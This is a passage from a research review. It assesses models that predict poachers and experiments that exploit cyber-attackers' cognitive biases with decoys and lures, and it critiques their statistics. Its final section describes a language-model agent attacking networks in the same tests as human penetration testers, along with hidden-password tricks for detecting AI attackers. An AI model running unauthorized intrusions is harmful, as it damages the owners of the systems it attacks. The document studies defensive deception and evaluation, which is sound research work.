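A model that counts this square as free of poaching will underestimate the risk. The error is worst in places rangers rarely visit, so a model trained on raw records partly learns where the rangers have been. If the park plans its patrols with that model, rangers will keep going to the same places and the gap in the records will remain.

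*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WildFlow, a program that estimates the two probabilities separately. One component estimates the chance that poachers are active in each square from its terrain, its weather and last month's patrols there and nearby. Another estimates the chance that a patrol of a given length would find signs of them. Because data are scarce, the program starts from a simple linear model's forecast and learns to correct it.

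They tested WildFlow on past records from Queen Elizabeth and from Murchison Falls, another Ugandan park, training on three years at a time and predicting the next. They scored the predictions by combining the share of predicted detections that were real with the share of real detections that the model predicted, where 1 is perfect. WildFlow averaged 0.41 at Murchison Falls and 0.21 at Queen Elizabeth, compared with 0.38 and 0.19 for the best alternatives. Without the detection component, its average at Murchison Falls fell to 0.30, a much larger difference than the one between WildFlow and the best alternative.

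This tested only prediction, and only in areas around past hotspots. Kong and colleagues planned field trials at Murchison Falls and at Cross River National Park in Nigeria.

### Sending rangers to check the predictions

*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared 41 models on the Queen Elizabeth records before the first field test of this line of work. A group of decision trees, which sort squares by a series of simple questions, beat CAPTURE, a more complex model related to quantal response. CAPTURE sometimes predicted an almost certain attack on 80% of the squares. Although it was designed for poaching data, the records were too sparse and noisy for such a complex model.

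Rangers then spent a month patrolling two areas, each of about 9 square kilometres, where the decision trees predicted attacks. They recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, including a dead elephant and a store of ten antelope snares, compared with a historical average of 2.3 a month. Nineteen of the 25 were signs of trespassing. The test had no control group, and the researchers had deliberately chosen areas that rangers seldom patrolled, so the historical average was bound to be low.

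*Taking it for a Test Drive* (Gholami, Ford and colleagues, 2017) added a comparison between areas the model rated high-risk and low-risk. From November 2016 to March 2017, rangers at Queen Elizabeth patrolled 27 areas of 9 square kilometres each without knowing the model's ratings. They made 15 snare sightings in the five high-risk areas and four in the 22 low-risk areas, despite walking less than half as far in the high-risk areas. Per kilometre walked, the high-risk rate was about nine times the low-risk rate.

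The evidence is weaker than it looks from those totals, because snares cluster. Rangers found snares in only two of the five high-risk areas and three of the 22 low-risk ones. If the predictions had been worthless, chance would have put at least two of the five areas with snares in the high-risk group about 22% of the time.

In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) ran larger tests at Murchison Falls and at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They again chose rarely patrolled areas and hid the risk ratings from the rangers. The table gives the number of patrolled squares, each one square kilometre, where rangers found signs of poaching.

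| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017** | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| **Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018** | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| **Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019** | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| **Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019** | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The Srepok results are more convincing than those from Murchison Falls. In the first Srepok trial, rangers covered between 2.3 and 2.8 km per square in every risk group, so extra searching can't explain the difference. At Murchison Falls, rangers searched the high-risk squares harder even though they didn't know the ratings. In the first trial there, they walked about 4 km in each high-risk square and 1.3 km in each low-risk one. Per kilometre walked, they found poaching in fewer high-risk squares than low-risk ones. Dividing by distance overcorrects, because a square counts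 only once however far rangers walk in it, but the first Murchison trial is still weak evidence for the model. Kong and colleagues intend to keep patrol effort similar across risk groups in their planned trials.

In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the usual 200 or 300. The increase doesn't measure the benefit of the predictions, because rangers also visited medium- and low-risk areas as part of the test, and the sanctuary had more than doubled its staff since 2016.

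### Testing the patrols themselves

The tests that compared risk groups in Queen Elizabeth, Murchison Falls and Srepok checked whether the model could tell dangerous areas from safe ones. They didn't compare a park that used the model's patrol plan with one that didn't. Xu, Gholami and colleagues report that allowing for uncertainty in the predictions increases snare detection by 30% on average, but they calculated this figure from the model. They scored each plan with a formula that penalises uncertainty, which favours the plan designed to avoid uncertainty.

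Critchlow, Plumptre and colleagues came closer to testing the patrols in *Improving Law Enforcement Effectiveness and Efficiency in Protected Areas* (2016). They used rangers' records to redirect patrols at Queen Elizabeth, and detections of illegal activity rose by more than 250% in some cases without additional resources. According to Gholami and colleagues, the test covered nine patrol posts, and detections rose significantly in two of the three areas chosen for extra attention. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes a later trial of a route planner in Malaysia, where rangers found many signs of people and animals. The trial had no comparison, so we can't tell whether other routes would have done as well. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses a more flexible model of poachers and plans patrols to withstand errors in it, but evaluates them on artificial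 and historical data.

Even a large rise in detections doesn't show that poaching has fallen, because rangers may be finding more snares by looking in better places while poachers set as many as before. Rytwinski, Pickles and colleagues (2026), in *The evidence base for ranger patrol effectiveness in conservation*, note that before their review nobody had systematically examined the evidence that patrols reduce threats to wildlife.

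### Poachers who move

Patrols can also change where poachers go. To measure this, Xu, Perrault and colleagues estimated the chance of finding illegal activity in each square from its general attractiveness and the current and earlier patrol effort there. The estimate has to account for current effort because rangers who cut back their patrols will find fewer snares even if the poachers haven't reacted. When earlier effort was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a detection were 4% to 26% lower, depending on the period.

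They interpret this as deterrence, but part of the reason may be that a snare rangers remove in January can't be found in February, whether or not the poacher has been deterred. The two parks may also not provide independent evidence. All three sets of estimates for Murchison Falls are almost identical to sets for Queen Elizabeth, even though two of these matches are between different time periods, which would be a strange coincidence if the data were separate.

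The same analysis found more poaching in squares next to those where poaching had recently been detected. Xu, Perrault and colleagues conclude that patrols push poachers into nearby squares, but poaching that persists in one part of a park would produce the same pattern. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) provides better evidence because it uses past patrols in neighbouring squares instead of past detections. At Queen Elizabeth, more poaching followed increased patrols in neighbouring squares. However, this was not an experiment, and rangers may have increased their patrols in areas where they already expected poaching.

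A patrol plan can fail if poachers do move, even when the predictions behind it were accurate. The planner in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* models each square as having its own poacher, who decides only whether to set snares there, so it can't account for a poacher who is driven out of one square and moves to the next.

Records can show patterns, such as the kinds of terrain where rangers keep finding snares at Srepok. But those patterns formed under the defences in place at the time, and the attacker may behave differently under a defence that nobody has tried. At the two depots, a blind raider and a sighted one posing as blind can leave the same record while the guard covers A two nights in three. Even after another hundred raids on A, the defender couldn't tell what would happen to B if the guard stayed at A every night.

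## Experiments with human attackers

In an experiment, researchers can change the defence and watch how people respond, which they can't do with records of past attacks. They can also measure how much a defender gains by inferring something about the attacker, but only if the defence depends on what each attacker has already done. If every participant meets the same decoys, researchers can measure the effect of the decoys but not the benefit of inference.

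### Fitting a model to people's choices

In a laboratory security game, participants play the attacker. They see what each target is worth and how likely a guard is to be there, then choose one to attack. The researchers look for the model that makes the recorded choices most probable.

For quantal response, this means estimating one number, the precision. Suppose 100 people each play the raider at the two depots once, with the guard at A 80% of the time, so that A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.8. If 70 of them choose B, the best-fitting precision is

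$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(70/30)}{0.8-0.4} \approx 2.1.$$

The looser version, called subjective utility quantal response, scores each target as a weight $w_r$ times the reward minus a weight $w_c$ times the probability of meeting a guard. The same 70 choices then show only that

$$0.6\,w_c - w_r \approx 0.85,$$

which many pairs of weights satisfy. As with the intruder in the yard, a change of conditions can separate them. If the guard stood at A half the time and only 20 people in 100 chose B, the weights would have to be about 1.4 for reward and 3.7 for the guard.

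Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, found a similar problem in games with many rounds. They concluded that nobody could learn a reliable model from the participants' choices because the participants had faced too narrow a range of situations, not because there was too little data. Earlier models had assumed that enough data from the first rounds would give a reliable picture of the attacker.

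The earlier models also left out how people adapt. Someone may attack B in the second round only because they were caught at A in the first, but a model with fixed weights would treat the change as noise or as a weaker interest in A. Kar and colleagues' model, SHARP, accounts for whether each past attack succeeded. It predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations from behaviour in similar ones, and allows for people's tendency to misjudge probabilities, for example by treating a 10% chance of capture as if it were larger.

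In a repeated game, a defender can observe each round's attacks, refit its model of the attackers and change the patrol in response. But researchers usually fit these models to many people's pooled choices, so the resulting defence suits a group, such as a population of poachers, and may not suit any individual in it.

### The GAMBiT experiments

Participants in a computer intrusion can do far more than choose between targets. In 2023 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a programme called *ReSCIND*. It aims to slow intruders down by exploiting their cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. The plan included "sensors" that infer a bias from ordinary network data, "triggers" that bring the bias out, and algorithms that adapt the defence automatically.

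GAMBiT was one of the programme's projects. Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, published its data in August 2025, and Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, reported the results in December. Volunteers had to pass a screening questionnaire and a test of hacking skill. For the second and third rounds, 238 people expressed interest, 73 passed the test and 42 finished. With 19 from the first round, this made 61 participants. (The August paper counts two fewer in the third round.)

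Each participant spent two eight-hour days attacking a private copy of a simulated small-business network. The network had 38 virtual machines, 13 of them on the only complete route to the most valuable data. The researchers recorded keystrokes, network traffic and intrusion alerts, and the participants kept notes and filled in hourly reports. The first and third rounds included triggers, while the second, with 20 people, used the same network without them.

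The table describes the five triggers that participants met most often. The published percentages imply that the counts come from a group of 19.

| Trigger | Intended bias | Met it | Interacted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Password-protected decoy** | sunk cost (persisting because of effort already spent) | 18 | 10 |
| **Command altered to close the attacker's session** | confirmation bias (discounting evidence against one's theory) and sunk cost | 14 | 8 |
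| **Accounts with administrators' names but not their powers** | base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) | 13 | 9 |
| **Note offering untested passwords** | loss aversion (minding losses more than equal gains) | 17 | 12 |
| **Files with eye-catching names** | availability (favouring what comes easily to mind) | 10 | 6 |

Some of these triggers may not exploit biases. The false administrator accounts belonged to the group that normally has administrator powers, but a separate setting removed those powers. An attacker who tried one was relying on a rule that holds on most networks, so the accounts could fool even a perfectly rational attacker who didn't know about the setting.

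### How the sensors infer a bias

The main GAMBiT sensor starts with the alerts from an intrusion detector. A language model turns them into a timed list of attack techniques, and a second program uses the list to update its estimates of five biases. Continuing with a technique that keeps failing counts as evidence of confirmation bias, and choosing names that contain words like "admin" as evidence of availability bias. For sunk cost, the program assumes that the attacker keeps working on a machine as long as

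$$\text{expected reward} \ge -\kappa \times \text{cost already sunk},$$

where $\kappa$ measures the strength of the bias. An attacker without the bias stops when the expected reward falls below zero. One with $\kappa = 0.5$ who has already spent 4 units of effort continues until it expects to lose more than 2.

The sensors and the triggers don't always define a bias the same way. The note with untested passwords is meant to make loss-averse attackers take a risky shortcut, but the sensor treats avoiding risky actions as the sign of loss aversion. Going after an account because of its administrator-style name counts as base-rate neglect in the trigger's design but as availability bias in the sensor. The sensor tests for base-rate neglect by checking whether the attacker repeats what just worked and abandons what just failed, which a sensible attacker would often do too.

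The defender program was also meant to receive the five estimates scaled to add up to one. An attacker with none of these biases would then still appear to have some, just as a defender in the barrier game puts all its belief in the listed maps even if the true map is not among them.

The sensors' inferences did not affect the triggers during the experiments. Every participant in a round received the same triggers, and Beltz and colleagues leave adaptive triggers to future work.

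### What the triggers changed

The clearest effect was on where participants spent their effort. In the control group, 68% of commands went to machines on the route to the data, compared with 50% in the third-round trigger group ($p = 0.003$). One sentence in the December paper reverses this result, but the averages and the rest of the analysis support it. Participants facing triggers used a larger share of their attack techniques on the machine holding the note with the untested passwords.

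Control participants also got further into the network than either trigger group ($p = 0.0495$), although most people in the study never got past the second of 12 stages. The intrusion detector raised more alerts on one early machine when triggers were present ($p = 0.038$). The presence of the password-protected decoy, however, was associated with fewer alerts.

The usual correction for making three main comparisons requires a $p$-value below about 0.017. Only the result for the diversion of commands meets that threshold, and it would still be significant after correcting for 16 comparisons. However, the measure of diversion is rough, because it assigns each command to whichever machine the participant last named.

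Two features of the design make the cause uncertain. The groups took part at different times, the controls from November 2024 to January 2025 and the third-round trigger group in February and March. The control network also lacked the decoys, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a bias from the effect of having more things to investigate. A control network with equally interesting decoys that didn't target a bias would have tested this.

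Some triggers did not measurably produce the intended effect. Participants who encountered the false administrator accounts didn't interact with administrator accounts significantly more often, or take longer to try to gain higher privileges. The altered command closed people's sessions but didn't lead to more attempts to log back in. There were more signs of downloading with the eye-catching files, but participants spent little time on the machine that held them. Beltz and colleagues estimate that people spent the longest on the false accounts and the password note. But the control group had no triggers to spend time on, so these estimates don't show how much of that time participants would otherwise have used well.

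Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, reanalysed data from 33 participants in the second and third rounds. They counted 1,964 uses of 11 kinds of attack technique and found that the presence of triggers didn't predict which kinds people used ($p = 0.19$). This is compatible with the diversion result, since the triggers may have changed where people attacked but not which techniques they used.

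Scores on four psychological scales appeared to predict which techniques attackers chose. For example, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of reflective thinking moved between machines 2.3 times as often, relative to how often they scanned the network. However, the counts varied about 3.6 times as much as the statistical model assumed. This normally makes tests too lenient, although Kim and colleagues say it made theirs more cautious. After a rough correction, two of the four scales are still significant overall, but none of the 12 reported individual links is, including the one with reflective thinking.

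### Loss aversion and ambiguity aversion

Other researchers have tried to infer biases without testing a defence. *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for every persistence technique in participants' notes, meaning a step taken to keep access to a machine. The researchers reasoned that an attacker who fears losing access will take more of these steps. Seventeen participants used about 14 each, with a range from 6 to 27.

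People who described themselves as less willing to take risks used more persistence techniques ($p = 0.045$). But willingness to take risks was one of four predictors in a regression that was not significant as a whole ($p = 0.13$), and two scales more closely related to loss aversion predicted nothing. The published statistics also imply that the regression included 19 participants instead of 17.

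A real defender would have trouble using this method because it can't read the attacker's notes. Kim and colleagues looked for persistence in network alerts and found it for only one of their 33 participants.

In *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) looked for ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. An attacker with this preference might attack a standard, well-documented service rather than a custom program that could be easier to break into. Their model raises its estimate of an attacker's ambiguity aversion when the attacker faces great uncertainty and picks the safer option over one that is less predictable but potentially more rewarding.

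Carney and colleagues applied the model to 1,583 observations of 29 GAMBiT participants. It gave a probability above one half in 15% of cases, whereas the project's loss-aversion model never did. The new model therefore makes more confident judgements, but whether they are correct is unknown because nobody had independently measured the participants' ambiguity aversion. Carney and colleagues suspect that the participants had little reason to avoid the unknown, because a failed attempt had almost no consequences for them. They also say that a definitive test would need a defender that acts on the inference and checks whether the attacker's behaviour changes as predicted.

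### Capture-the-flag contests

Capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers compete to find hidden pieces of text, provide shorter and more controlled tests. SRI's *Adaptive Security Through Cognitive Exploitation for Defense (ASCEND)*, another ReSCIND project, collected data from 327 contestants in 59 countries. *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (Hitaj, Denker and colleagues, 2025) analysed two of the project's contests, held at conferences in Bangkok and Turin.

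One experiment tested representativeness bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it resembles the available evidence. Each contestant faced two similar websites, each with one flawed page and one safe page. Only one site had the trigger, a server log that mostly mentioned the safe page.

- On the first site, half the log entries concerned the safe page and a tenth concerned the flawed one. The control version had no log.
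- On the second site, the shares were 60% and 30%. The control version had a log of irrelevant messages.

The logs were the same for everyone who received them. The logs did not significantly change which page people tried first in either challenge. The only differences were in how long people spent on pages of the second site. In Bangkok, people who saw the misleading log spent an average of 31 seconds on the safe page, compared with 10 seconds for the others ($p = 0.016$). In Turin, people who saw the misleading log spent less time on the flawed page, 6 seconds instead of 17 ($p = 0.008$).

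Hitaj and colleagues conclude that this challenge significantly diverted attackers, but the evidence is weak. The Bangkok comparison involved seven people with the misleading log and nine without. Its $p$-value is consistent with a test that counted each page visit as an independent observation. With 16 independent people, the same test statistic would give about 0.026. There are also eight possible comparisons, across two events, two challenges and two kinds of page, and neither result passes the usual correction for that many. Even if the effect is real, a 20-second delay matters only if the defence can repeat it many times.

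In *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (Yang, Grandel and colleagues, 2025), 17 students attacked web applications. One task offered rewards of $5, $10 and $20 for three successive stages, and anyone who continued and failed would lose everything won so far. Nobody stopped to protect their winnings. The students may have cared more about the challenge than the money, or the sums may have been too small. They all received $50 in the end, though the researchers had told them their pay depended on performance.

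In the other task, the students could search for eight flags for as long as they liked. Six of them later wrote that they were satisfied they had finished, and these six found about two fewer flags than the rest ($p = 0.029$). Yang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to satisfaction of search, the tendency to stop looking after finding something. But they grouped the students afterwards, based on the students' own comments, so weaker students may have found fewer flags and failed to realise that more remained. Everyone saw the same application, with no defence designed to make them stop early.

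### A lure that worked regardless of bias scores

Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of these experiments, published in January 2026 as *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*. They paid 33 professional and amateur hackers 150 dollars an hour to complete two one-hour missions, one under control conditions and one with the lure, in varying order. Comparing each hacker's two missions removes much of the variation in skill that obscured the GAMBiT results.

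In both missions, one server ran software with a recent flaw and the other ran an old program that did not belong on an up-to-date Windows machine. The researchers meant the old program to look suspicious to a careful attacker. In the experimental mission, they added about 20 files to the server with the old program that looked like the data the hackers were trying to steal.

| Outcome | Control | With the lure | $p$ |
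|---|---|---|---|
| **Interactions with the old server (median)** | 40 | 104 | 0.032 |
| **Decoy files taken (median)** | 0 | 1 | <0.001 |
| **Irrelevant files taken (mean)** | 0.45 | 1.12 | 0.032 |
| **Time on the old server (median)** | 8.9 | 13.6 | 0.14 |

The hackers stole the real data about as often in both missions ($p = 0.55$), so the lure attracted attention but did not protect the target. The strongest result in the table was almost inevitable because the control mission had no decoy files to take. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that the extra files may explain part of the other differences.

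Everyone faced the same lure, but the researchers also tested whether they could have predicted who would fall for it. Before the missions, participants answered standard questions that measure base-rate neglect. Their scores didn't predict how much the lure affected them or match the signs of bias that the researchers extracted from behaviour on the network. One of those signs, a preference for attacking the old server, was associated with a larger increase in interactions with that server ($p = 0.031$), though the two measures overlap. Bhat and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a defender can use the lure without knowing anything about the attacker. But the experiment therefore gives little reason to think that inferring an individual's bias would improve the defence.

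The hackers may not have neglected the base rate. Most of those who answered a later survey knew that such programs are rare on Windows servers. But the flaw in the old program was exploitable, and trying to exploit it took a few minutes in an exercise where being caught had no serious consequences.

Another ReSCIND team, from the company GrammaTech, tested 14 biases on dozens of participants. Fry's *The Cyberpsychology of Hackers* lists base-rate neglect among the less promising ones. The more promising ones included sunk cost, the gambler's fallacy (expecting luck to even out) and the "hot stove" effect, in which one bad experience puts people off trying again. GrammaTech also tested whether hackers overvalue a machine after receiving its password as a gift. The gift made no visible difference, because nearly everyone stayed on the machine whether or not the researchers had tried to influence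 them.

Not all of the data collected has led to published results. Beltz and colleagues report in their August paper that a questionnaire study of 111 cyber experts found that 81% of the biases observed in earlier psychology also appeared in cyber problems. The same team then ran a test on a simulated network in July and August 2025. In *On-Range Cyber CogVuln Study (PsyCCDef)*, Gonzalez, Aggarwal and colleagues list groups of 11 to 16 people and predict that the triggers will have a medium or large effect. A study with groups of 11 and 12 people has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.2 standard deviations. In one scenario, the average session lasted 15 hours with triggers and 4 hours without, but a few people leaving their sessions open could produce such a gap.

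IARPA planned ReSCIND to last 45 months. In May 2026, *Comparing the Cognitive Vulnerabilities of Human Pen-Testers to an LLM* (Inoue and Fry, 2026) described it as recently concluded. None of the ReSCIND experiments described here adapted its triggers to an individual attacker, so they did not test the programme's aim of automatic adaptation.

### Attackers who expect a trap

The hackers in these experiments also had little reason to hide their biases. Bhat and colleagues scheduled their survey about rare software after the missions so it wouldn't reveal what they were testing. Real intruders may learn that defenders use such triggers. Hitaj and colleagues cite the Tularosa Study, an earlier study of professional hackers, in which just telling participants that deception might be present affected their progress.

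Suspicion could help the defender if it makes attackers waste time checking genuine files. It could also help an attacker who knows how the sensors work. Such an attacker could fake a sunk-cost bias by attacking a worthless machine for an hour, wait for the defender to add more decoys of that kind, and then ignore them. This is the same trick as the sighted raider pretending to be blind. Testing for it would require a defence that adapts and participants who know that it does.

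### The same triggers on an AI agent

Inoue and Fry gave the same tasks to human penetration testers and a language-model agent, and compared their susceptibility to 13 biases. The agent appeared much more prone to base-rate neglect than the people, so at least one weakness that defenders have tried to exploit in humans may be greater in machines.

Other triggers failed against the agent for reasons unrelated to judgement. To produce a hot stove effect, the researchers made a harshly worded warning pop up when an attacker took a particular action. But the agent read the page's entire source code as soon as the page loaded, so it saw the warning before doing anything wrong and carried on. For the same reason, a defence that monitored which parts of a page a visitor opened worked against people but not against the agent. The agent also worked much faster than people and had no sense of time,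 which makes it a poor target for triggers that rely on impatience.

A defender may therefore have to infer whether the attacker is a person or a program before choosing a trigger. To help with this, the defender could put a false password in a page's source code that never appears on the screen. A visitor who tries the password has read the code. That visitor could be a skilled person, but one who tries the password within a second of the page loading is probably a program.
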